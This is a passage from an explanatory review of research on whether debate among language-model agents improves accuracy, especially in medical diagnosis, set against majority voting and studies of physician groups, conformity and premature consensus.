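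The zeros in the table are partly a result of the prompt, in which Ke and colleagues gave the first resident the personality of someone who makes swift assumptions but welcomes feedback. Human doctors reading the same text were right 27% of the time at the first attempt, and GPT-4 Turbo would probably have been right in some cases too if it had been told to be careful. Some of the agents' later improvement therefore came from correcting haste that the prompt had caused.

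The final score also counts a correct second choice. In a case of thiamine deficiency, the first resident ranked the right diagnosis first in three runs of one design and second in the other two. This rule did not favour the agents over the human doctors, who could name three diagnoses. But the doctors' score rose from 27% to 48% without any discussion when their extra choices were counted, so some of the agents' rise from zero must also come from counting the second choice.

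The selection of cases matters more, because every first diagnosis was wrong and the devil's advocate was therefore right to object every time. On an ordinary ward, many first diagnoses are right, and the same agent would object to those as well. The experiment could not measure how often such objections replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the earlier formula, p was zero, so the final accuracy was the recovery rate. If a recovery rate of 76% held elsewhere and the corruption rate were 10%, discussion would help any group that started below about 88% accuracy. With a corruption rate of 30%, the break-even point would fall to about 72%.

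The results also do not establish which team was best. The difference between 51 and 61 out of 80 is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, even if one treats five runs of the same case as five separate cases.

### Whether one agent would have done as well

Ke and colleagues did not test an agent that reconsidered its own diagnosis alone. The agents received no new evidence during the discussion, so they found the right diagnoses using only the case text and what GPT-4 Turbo had learned in training. One agent might have found them too if prompted to list the findings its diagnosis did not explain and then name an alternative.

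Results from other experiments are mixed. In Du and colleagues' test, the agent that reflected alone lost accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics test, GPT-4 Turbo working alone corrected a far smaller share of its errors than the teams did here. But those errors came from genuine attempts to answer correctly, and a deliberately hasty diagnosis should be easier to improve.

Better instructions can give a single model some of the benefit of a team. In *Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (2025), a team of specialist agents generally outperformed a single model at diagnosing headaches caused by another illness. But a team without clinical guidelines did not always beat a single model that had them in its prompt.

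*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that test diagnoses as well as argue about them. A specialist agent edits the written case, for example by removing or reversing a finding, and measures how far the probability of its diagnosis falls. A large fall means the diagnosis depends on that finding. The agents share these results over several rounds, and if they still disagree, a judge decides.

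In one case, a man developed fluid in his lungs after surgery for bleeding in the brain. The agent playing a lung specialist diagnosed a primary lung condition. The agents playing a neurosurgeon and an independent clinician pointed to the timing of the brain injury, and the lung specialist changed its answer to the correct one, fluid in the lungs caused by that injury. Supporters of discussion have this kind of correction in mind, where the first hypothesis explains the most obvious symptom and another agent connects that symptom to an earlier event.

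Across three sets of cases, agents running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a mix of right and wrong diagnoses, and through discussion they corrected more wrong ones than they spoiled right ones. You and colleagues put the corrections at 32.3%, 12.5% and 12.0%, but their wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all diagnoses or only of the wrong ones, so it would be unsafe to use them as recovery rates.

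They also removed parts of the system one at a time. Accuracy fell most without the edited cases, from 43.3% to 23.3%. Removing the rounds of discussion lowered it less. The test used only 30 cases, so the largest drop amounts to six diagnoses. If the ranking holds up, a way to check evidence contributes more than discussion does. This would fit "truth wins", because an agent that can show which finding supports its answer is more likely to persuade the others.

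### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

The agents in these experiments received a fixed case, so they could not order a test that was missing from it. MAI-DxO, a system from Microsoft, can order tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces the system along with a benchmark based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system begins with a few sentences about a patient. It then sends questions and test orders to another model, which has the full case file and releases only what each request would have uncovered. A third model grades the final diagnosis, and the researchers estimate the cost of the tests.

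A single language model plays all five doctors on the panel:

- Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three likeliest diagnoses and updates the list after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for anchoring, raises contrary evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would be as informative.
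- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel may give a diagnosis only when its certainty passes a threshold. This rule is meant to prevent premature closure. The table shows results with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and for 21 general doctors who worked without reference materials on the 56 most recent cases.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
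|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| One panel with a budget | about 80% | about $2,400 |
| One panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |

The panel without a budget solved about ten more cases than o3 alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The panel also spent much less on tests, so o3's problem was choosing the wrong tests more than ordering too few. Most of the other models gained more from the panel, and Nori and colleagues reported an average improvement of 11 points across models. The increase from 81.9% to 85.5% came from running several panels independently and having another panel choose among their diagnoses. That gain came more from pooling than from discussion, although the combined panels could also draw on more test results.

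These comparisons do not isolate the effect of discussion. The single model had a short prompt with almost no advice on how to diagnose, while the panel had a challenger, a ranked list of diagnoses, rules for choosing tests, cost control and a threshold for stopping. Nori and colleagues tested variants that changed the budget, the access to tests or the number of panels, but none that removed an individual role. One agent with the same list and rules might have done as well, and Dr. Challenger's contribution is unknown, although other researchers have tested devil's advocates separately.

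Nori and colleagues read through cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed. They credit Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger with changing the panel's direction where o3 alone seemed to anchor. In their main example, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. But Dr. Hypothesis had raised the possibility of a poison in the first round, so the panel avoided an early mistake rather than correcting one.

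A later evaluation appeared in *Science* in October 2026. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a patient from that evaluation with repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. Working alone, GPT-5 focused on nerve disease and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. The panel linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's earlier stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and confirmed scurvy. This case better illustrates how a panel can keep a neglected symptom in view, though a single chosen case cannot show how often that happens.

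According to a Korean report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases overall, compared with 22% for general doctors without reference materials and 36% for doctors who could consult textbooks and the internet. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

Beating doctors is weak evidence that discussion helps, because single models can do it too. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study in which one OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that, according to data in the *Science* paper, much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the panel added to it. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the panel's gains were limited in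 emergency cases. Those cases are more typical of everyday practice, and a strong model may make fewer mistakes on them for a panel to correct.

Microsoft has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's recommendations with doctors'. To measure what the panel contributes, the study would also need to include a single agent running on the same model, with the same access to tests and equally detailed instructions.

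## The case that discussion entrenches early mistakes

Microsoft's panel may give a diagnosis only once its certainty passes a threshold. Researchers who think discussion entrenches mistakes would expect this rule to give little protection, because a group can become more certain without learning anything new. In their view, the problem starts when agents first read one another's answers. Each agent sees how many others agree with it and treats the number as evidence. Agents in the minority switch, and everyone reports more confidence. If the debate is set to end when all the agents agree, it ends at this point. If it continues, the group treats the question as settled, even when a correction is offered later.

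Agreement can mislead when agents copy one another. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and each agent is right 70% of the time. If three agents independently reach the same answer, it is right about 93% of the time (0.7³ divided by 0.7³ + 0.3³). If one agent answers and the other two copy it, the answer is right only 70% of the time. All three agents agree in both cases, and a group that mistakes copying for independent agreement will be far too confident and see little reason to look for more evidence.

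### Twenty groups of doctors and a misleading patient

In *Explicit Reasoning, Confirmation Bias, and Illusory Transactive Memory*, Tschan, Semmer and colleagues (2009) observed something similar among physicians. They gave 20 groups a simulated emergency in which some of the patient's symptoms pointed to the wrong diagnosis. Six groups found the right diagnosis on their own, eight found it with help and six missed it.

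*Human factors in resuscitation* (Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues, 2010), by members of the same team, describes the case in more detail. Each group of three hospital physicians treated a computer-controlled manikin. It was in anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction, after receiving penicillin, but its complaints suggested a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest presses on a lung. Listening with a stethoscope should have ruled this out, because a pneumothorax makes the two lungs sound different and the researchers had programmed the manikin's lungs to sound the same. When they ran the scenario without the misleading complaints, 17 of 20 groups made the correct diagnosis.

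In half of the misled groups, at least one physician reported hearing a difference between the lungs, or no breath sounds on one side. This happened more often in the groups that missed the diagnosis. No colleague corrected these reports, even when several physicians had listened to the chest. The first hypothesis had apparently changed what these physicians heard, and their reports then gave the rest of the group a false reason to believe it.

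Another problem was that physicians often read the patient's chart without reporting the important information in it, and their colleagues took their silence to mean that the chart contained nothing important. Tschan and colleagues call this "illusory transactive memory". In transactive memory, group members rely on one another to know different things, but here they were relying on knowledge that nobody had passed on.

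The study does not show that the physicians would have done better alone, because it did not test individuals on the same case. Groups were more likely to find the diagnosis if they explained how the findings fitted together, or thought aloud to the whole room, than if they only stated a diagnosis. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because a physician who already suspects the right answer has more to explain.

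### Groupthink and its critics

The best-known theory of how groups entrench mistakes is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971. Janis argued that closely knit groups under stress value agreement so highly that members suppress their doubts, consider few alternatives and ignore warnings. His evidence came from case studies of political disasters, such as the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba.

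Experiments have given Janis's theory of groupthink little support. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes an experiment from 2000 that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two were confirmed, and seven results were significantly opposite to what it predicted. Other research found more dissent in cohesive groups, where the theory predicts less. *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, gives Janis some support. In that work, groups made poor decisions when cohesion was combined with a threat to members' self-esteem.

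Neither condition has an obvious counterpart in a panel of language models. The idea that groups can seek agreement too eagerly does carry over, and Aldag points out that it predates groupthink, citing Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity. Records of agents' own discussions are better evidence about agents than Janis's theory.

### Where 3,211 discussions went wrong

For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks in finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, programming and questions that require linking several facts. Of these tasks, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and the researchers classified the 3,211 of those failures that had lasted more than one round. An earlier project, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had collected more than 1,600 annotated records from seven systems, but Pitre and colleagues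 concentrated on how answers spread between agents.

The groups usually had three, five or seven agents, all running on open-weight models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to gpt-oss-120B. Stronger models might behave differently. Most of the tasks outside programming used the standard debate format, in which agents answered separately in round 1 and shared answers, explanations and confidence scores from round 2. A standard debate ended when everyone agreed or after five rounds, and a moderator chose the answer if the agents still disagreed.

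In round 1, most errors were individual ones, such as misreading the question. In round 2, individual errors became less common, errors of agreement became more common, and the total number of errors peaked. In later rounds, agents made fewer new errors but more often failed to correct old ones. This pattern is consistent with the first exchange spreading one agent's mistake to the group. But round 2 is the first round in which agents can defer to one another, so errors of agreement could hardly have appeared sooner, and many debates ended before the later rounds.

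Groups that agreed in round 1, before any discussion, were right about 82% of the time, compared with about 46% for groups that went on to discuss the question. The questions that divided the agents were presumably harder, so the difference does not show that discussion made the answers worse.

As critics of discussion predict, the agents' confidence rose more between the first and last rounds in discussions that ended wrong (10.5 points on average) than in those that ended right (5.5 points). The wrong groups went from about 79 out of 100 to 89, and the right groups from about 88 to 93, with the starting scores calculated from the final ones. Confidence therefore separated right groups from wrong ones less well after discussion than before it, which is a problem for any system that stops once its agents report enough confidence.

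The table gives the number of failed discussions in which Pitre and colleagues found each kind of error. One discussion can appear in several rows. The middle four rows list forms of premature consensus.

| Error | Discussions | Share of 3,211 |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus, all forms | 1,913 | 59.6% |
| Agreeing because others agree | 1,053 | 32.8% |
| Lock-in to an early answer | 571 | 17.8% |
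| Closure on uncertain or incomplete evidence | 367 | 11.4% |
| Agreement that hides an unresolved conflict | 153 | 4.8% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 1,993 | 62.1% |

Pitre and colleagues use "premature closure" only for the 367 discussions that stopped with evidence missing. Agents that accept an answer because others hold it also stop searching before they have tested the answer, so the total of 1,913 is closer to what doctors mean by the term. In 300 discussions, agents ignored or did not share a relevant result from a tool or document, much like the physicians who kept quiet about the chart.

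Early agreement also tended to come before other errors. Agents ignored a later correction in 16.5% of discussions that had already reached a premature consensus, about 1.6 times the rate in comparable discussions that had not. Premature consensus also followed ignored corrections, and Pitre and colleagues do not claim to have shown that either causes the other.

Language models did most of the labelling, mainly the small model GPT-5.4-nano. Pitre and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human ones on 200 discussions, each labelled by three people. The automatic labels scored 0.84, where 1 means that no label was missing or wrongly added. That is good agreement, but the people also knew that every discussion had failed.

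### Whether successful discussions look different

An error that is common in failed discussions may be just as common in successful ones, so a catalogue of failures cannot show that the error causes failure. Pitre and colleagues therefore labelled 500 discussions that had reached the right answer, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Faulty reasoning was equally common in successful and failed discussions, at 35%. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of the successful discussions and 71% of the failed ones, after adjustment for the mix of tasks. For wrong framings that persisted after a correction, the figures were 8% and 60%.

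The conclusion that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them must be partly true by definition. A group that ended with a wrong answer did not recover, and one that ended with a right answer must usually have dropped any wrong framing along the way. Premature consensus is a better test because agents can also agree too early on a right answer.

Even there, the comparison was uneven, because the labelling model was told when a group had failed and had to explain why, but was not told when one had succeeded. Hindsight may have led it to find more errors in the failed discussions.

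A smaller set of labels in the same paper avoids this problem. To train a program that predicts errors, Pitre and colleagues took one debate that ended right and one that ended wrong for each of 152 questions. A model labelled all 304 debates without access to the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134 of them, split almost evenly between right and wrong debates. Two separate labelling runs agreed on only 81% of debates, and the definition differed slightly from the earlier one. Still, much of the gap between 20% and 71% may come from hindsight or from harder questions. These agents often seem to agree without checking, which does no visible harm when the answer they agree on happens to be right.

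### What became of the initial majority

Whether the initial majority survives discussion is easier to measure, because it does not require judging why agents agreed. Pitre and colleagues report how often right and wrong initial majorities survived on the six question sets that did not involve programming. They report these figures as shares of all discussions, which can be used to calculate the recovery and corruption rates.

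| Questions | Right at the start | Recovery rate | Corruption rate | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | 36.8% | 20.3% | 5.4% | 47.7% |
| HotpotQA (linking facts) | 41.3% | 42.4% | 11.7% | 61.3% |
| MuSiQue (linking facts) | 21.1% | 20.6% | 8.3% | 35.6% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 54.3% | 28.9% | 2.6% | 66.0% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 7.2% | 60.5% | 5.3% | 63.0% |
| Ethics | 70.5% | 11.0% | 17.4% | 61.5% |
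| All six | 38.7% | 33.8% | 9.4% | 55.8% |

About a third of the groups that began with a wrong majority recovered during discussion, and about 9% of those that began with a right majority lost the correct answer. At these rates, discussion improves accuracy when it starts below about 78%. These groups started at 38.7%, and their accuracy rose by 17 points.

Pitre and colleagues emphasise that wrong majorities were more likely to stay wrong than to recover. Discussion did not necessarily keep them wrong, because some questions were probably too hard for every agent in the group, whatever the procedure. Discussions in which a minority started with the right answer are better evidence of entrenchment. The minority's answer prevailed over a wrong majority in 5.8% of all discussions, while in 13.5% the group overrode it and ended wrong.

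The exception is ethics, a set of moral judgements with two possible answers, where discussion lowered accuracy by 9 points. Over 800 discussions, groups abandoned a right majority answer 98 times and corrected a wrong one only 26 times. At these rates, discussion would break even at a starting accuracy of about 39%, far below where the groups began. An agent that is right about a moral question has no calculation or document to prove it, so "truth wins" has little chance of working. The people who built the test also chose which answers count as right, and some of the changes may reflect reasonable disagreement with them.

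The MedQA figures look wrong. MedQA is a multiple-choice exam, so guessing should produce far more than 7.2% right answers. Only about 2% of MedQA discussions started with a minority of agents recorded as having the right answer, yet 63% ended with the right answer. It is hard to believe that groups of three to seven agents almost never included one that started with the right option, yet found it more than half the time.

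Pitre and colleagues attribute the recovery on MedQA to more evidence-based discussion, but missing answers are a likelier explanation for at least part of it. In about half of the MedQA discussions, at least one response contained no usable answer, usually because the agent had reasoned about the case without choosing an option. If the scoring counted these responses as wrong, some "recoveries" happened only when an agent finally named an option. Missing answers cannot explain every wrong start, because the other half of the discussions had none. The program that read the first answers may also have misread some of them.

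Without MedQA, and with the other sets weighted by their number of runs, the recovery rate falls to about 27% and the corruption rate stays at about 9%. Accuracy then rises from roughly 44% to 55%, a gain of 11 points instead of 17. Even this gain may overstate how well discussion corrects mistakes, because missing answers were common on the other sets too, and supplying one is different from giving up a wrong hypothesis. In some runs only certain agents could see the supporting documents, so part of the gain may have come from sharing evidence, which is a real benefit of discussion but different from persuading another agent to abandon a mistake.

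### Debates that did worse than a vote

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found losses in accuracy much more often. They formed groups of three agents using GPT-4o-mini (the strongest model), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (the weakest). The groups answered 100 questions from each of three tests, covering common sense (CommonSenseQA), academic subjects (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), with five repetitions. The researchers compared majority votes on the agents' answers before and after debate. The table shows the percentage accuracy of six of the ten groups before and after debate.

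| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

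Across all ten groups, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including every one on CommonSenseQA. Wynn and colleagues stress that this happened even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. A group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on each test. It ended at 43.6% on MMLU, compared with 55.6% for a single Llama agent. A group of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent provides weaker evidence, because chance could produce its losses of 0.4 to 2.2 points.

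Some of these groups must have had high corruption rates. In a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents, accuracy on MMLU fell from 40% to 28% after debate. The group must have lost at least 12 of every 40 right answers, or 30%, and more if debate corrected any wrong ones.

Wynn and colleagues also followed individual agents and found that changes from right to wrong answers usually outnumbered changes from wrong to right. They infer that strong agents give way to weak ones more readily than weak agents learn from strong ones. The counts alone don't establish this, because strong agents start with more right answers to lose.

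In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to work out how much more likely a die is to show a number above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. It correctly subtracted 25% from 50% to get 25%. After reading the other agents' solutions, it changed its answer to 33.33% because it decided that the chance of a second even number was one in three, as if the first roll had removed one of the even faces. It made this mistake even though any agent could have checked the calculation.

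The instructions may have encouraged such changes. Wynn and colleagues asked every agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. In Pitre and colleagues' standard debates, a group that agreed in round 1 stopped there, which protected its right answers from further revision. This may partly explain why their groups gained about 12 points on academic questions while most of Wynn and colleagues' groups lost accuracy, although the models and the exact questions also differed. Neither team had agents reconsider alone for the same number of rounds, so some of the right answers lost during debate might have been lost without it.

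## The case for pooling independent answers without discussion

In 21 of the 30 comparisons that Wynn and colleagues made, the agents would have done better to vote on their first answers without discussion. Some researchers recommend this as a general rule. They argue that an ensemble beats a single agent because its members make different mistakes, which a vote can cancel. They think discussion adds little to this and may do harm by making the agents' answers depend on one another.

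### What a vote does to accuracy

The argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published a theorem about juries in 1785. Suppose that five agents choose between two answers, that each is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, which happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

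If five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078. A majority vote is therefore right about 68% of the time. With 25 agents the figure is about 85%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than a single agent when each agent is right less than half the time. If each agent is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 32% of the time in a group of five and about 15% in a group of 25.

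This matters for anchoring, because a misleading cue can turn a question that most agents would get right into one that most get wrong. Suppose that 20 questions in a set of 100 contain such a cue:

| Questions | Each agent right | Vote of five right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary questions | 70% | 84% |
| 20 with a misleading cue | 20% | 6% |
| All 100 | 60% | 68% |

Average accuracy rises by 8 points, about as much as in the first example. The average alone doesn't show that the vote has removed most of the right answers to the misleading questions. Adding more agents would bring the average close to 80% but no higher, because a very large group would get every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong.

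With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if it is the most common. Let p be the probability that a single answer is right, and c the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, derive that a large vote favours the right answer if p is greater than c/(1 + c). On a question with four options and evenly spread errors, c is one third and the threshold is 25%. If every error falls on the same option, c is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

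A misleading cue therefore damages a vote by lowering p and by drawing the errors to one answer. Medical students tested by Al Essa and colleagues showed both effects. Without the distracting detail, they gave the right diagnosis more often than the one the detail suggested. When the detail came first, they gave the suggested diagnosis more often than the right one. Although these results are averages over 12 cases, a vote among the students would probably have made the distraction more harmful.

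The calculations also assume independent errors, and correlated errors leave a vote less to cancel.

### Pooled diagnoses from doctors

In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) calculated how accurate pooled answers would have been on 1,572 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. At least ten people had answered each case alone, listing possible diagnoses in order. To pool the answers, Barnett and colleagues gave the first diagnosis on each list a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then added up the weights across the group and kept the three diagnoses with the highest totals. A group or an individual counted as right if any of their top three diagnoses matched one that the case's author had accepted.

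By this measure, individuals were right in 62.5% of cases, groups of two in about 75%, groups of five in about 80% and groups of nine in 85.6%. Groups of nine non-specialists were also right more often than single specialists working on cases in their own field (85.5% against 66.3%).

The top-three criterion is generous. Groups of nine were right in 70.3% of cases when only the first diagnosis on the combined list counted. The criterion might also favour groups, because a combined list would usually include three diagnoses, while a person who named only one had one chance to be right. Barnett and colleagues tested a stricter rule that counts only one diagnosis from each person and each group. Under that rule, groups of nine beat individuals by 19.7 points, compared with 23 points under the main rule, so most of the gain does not depend on the longer list.

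The cases on the platform came with the key findings already written down. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) uses data from two earlier experiments in which British general practitioners had to ask for the information they wanted. In one, doctors worked through nine written cases on a computer, and in the other, 30 doctors interviewed actors playing 12 patients. Blanchard and colleagues formed virtual groups of three to nine doctors and took each group's most common diagnosis.

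On average, pooling helped in both experiments, and larger groups did better, but the effect varied by case. In the written cases, doctors working alone were right 63% of the time, and pooling raised accuracy in eight of the nine cases. With the actors, doctors working alone were right 48% of the time, and pooling lowered accuracy in five of the 12 cases. Pooling generally did worst on the hardest cases, as the jury theorem predicts. Many doctors never requested the most informative finding, and if most of a group stop before the decisive test, a vote won't correct their mistake.

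Pooling was less likely to lower accuracy when a computer program listed possible diagnoses at the start of the consultation. Doctors who saw the actors and used the program were right 57% of the time on their own, and pooling lowered accuracy in only two of the 12 cases. Following the most confident member of a group was less successful than voting, and following the most experienced member generally lowered accuracy.

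Neither study compared pooling with discussion. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* (Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 15 studies of medical decisions that drew on several people. Only one, an experiment by Hautz and colleagues, compared working together with working alone, and in it pairs of students did better than individuals. That result does not show that discussion works better than a vote, and pairs are a poor test of voting because two people who disagree have no majority.

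### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. An agent with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one gives the right answer two times in three. (Strictly, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights and then draws its answer from those probabilities, but the overall chance of each answer is the same.) After each round, the agent reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it.

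Let A be an agent's weight on the right answer and S its total weight, so that its belief in the right answer is p = A/S. If the agent reads N answers and each is right with probability p, it should expect Np right ones. Its expected belief after the round is then

(A + Np)/(S + N) = (pS + pN)/(S + N) = p

Debate does not change an agent's expected belief in the right answer, which makes the belief a martingale. An agent may become more or less sure of the right answer in any one debate, but these changes average out over many debates.

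The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read one another. If the agents differ, the group's average belief can still be a martingale when every agent reads every other and all have the same total weight.

This and the view that discussion entrenches mistakes can both be true, as shown by a Pólya urn, a standard example in probability theory that is closely related to the model. The urn starts with two balls marked "right" and one marked "wrong". Each step draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same kind.

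After the first draw, the share of right balls is either 3/4 (with probability 2/3) or 1/2 (with probability 1/3). The average is still 2/3, and it stays there after every later draw. But each single run settles near a share of its own. The first draw moves the share by many points and the thousandth hardly moves it at all, so early luck largely decides where a run ends. The probability that the long-run share of right balls falls below x is x². It therefore falls below one half in a quarter of all runs, and in those runs the urn is locked in to the wrong answer. (A group of agents adds several balls at a time, so the quarter applies to the urn and is not a forecast for debates.)

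The urn also shows how discussion can make a majority vote less accurate without making any agent less accurate on average. If five agents each draw one ball from the original urn, putting it back each time, the majority is right 79% of the time. If they draw instead from an urn that has already been through a long run, the majority is right only 71% of the time. Each agent alone is right 67% of the time in both cases, but after the long run the agents share whatever bias the urn has acquired. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) makes the general point that debate may change the correlation between agents without raising their expected correctness.

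### Five agents, with and without debate

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and common sense. In the debates below, every agent read all the others' answers. The table gives average accuracy over the seven sets.

| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
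| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting accounts for all of the gain over a single agent, and longer debates did worse. For Qwen, however, the gap between voting and debate comes from one question set, simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. Across the other six sets, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. Llama still scored about 2.5 points lower with debate on those six. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods were within about a point of each other on all four sets tested.

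The arithmetic result is also hard to reconcile with the martingale model. A single Qwen agent was right on 81.4% of the questions, but the five debaters averaged 54.0% after one round of debate, and a martingale should not drop like that. Choi and colleagues cite the agents' nearly flat average accuracy from one round to the next as support for the model, but the lines they plot begin after the first round. The model seems to describe the later rounds of a debate better than the first, when agents first see one another's answers.

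Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how final answers are extracted. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, debate beat voting 75.3% to 67.0% when Choi and colleagues extracted answers as Du and colleagues had. After they told agents to state the final answer in a fixed format, voting won 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the gains reported in early papers on debate may therefore reflect errors in extracting answers.

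### Whether agents can judge an argument

In the model, agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, so a proof has no more influence than a guess. Supporters of debate object that this leaves out the purpose of debate. If agents can recognise a good argument, right answers should gain more support than they would from a count of answers alone.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds this ability to the model as a "private critique", the agent's own assessment of what it has read. If these assessments favour the truth on average, belief drifts towards the right answer and the process is no longer a martingale. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that give more weight to confident peers. Belief again drifts towards the right answer, as long as confidence is even mildly related to being right.

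Both proofs replace one assumption with another, and whether the new one holds depends on the agents and the task. In the discussions Pitre and colleagues recorded, agents' confidence predicted accuracy less well after they had talked than before. Blanchard and colleagues found that doctors' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy when the doctors interviewed actors. Critique can also move agents toward wrong answers, as it may have done on Pitre and colleagues' ethics questions, where discussion lowered accuracy.

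Choi and colleagues estimated how much an ideal critic could add by letting every agent keep a right answer once it had given one, which requires an answer key. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to 83%, well above a plain vote. When agents instead favoured the previous round's majority answer, which needs no key, they reached about 76%, slightly below the vote.

Agents may also change their answers less than the counting model implies. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 questions of political and social opinion. Instructions to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much agreement the models expressed, yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons a model ended with the option it had started with. Opinion questions have no right answer, so the study doesn't measure accuracy, but it is evidence that agents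 can argue at length without reconsidering.

### Debate and voting at equal cost

Three agents that debate for three rounds produce nine answers. Comparing them with a vote among only three answers favours debate, because the same amount of computation could have produced more votes. In 2026 several researchers corrected for this, each with a different measure of computation. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, matched the number of answers generated. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched the total number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, compared methods by estimated computing time.

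| Test | Models and questions | Debate | Vote at similar cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 open-weight models, four sets | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU-Pro | 70.0% | 68.7% |

These differences are all small. Ferreira and colleagues found a clear difference on only one of their four sets, common-sense questions, where voting won by 2.3 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 3.5. With the 1,000 questions Wunderlich and colleagues used, chance could easily produce a lead of 1.3 points.

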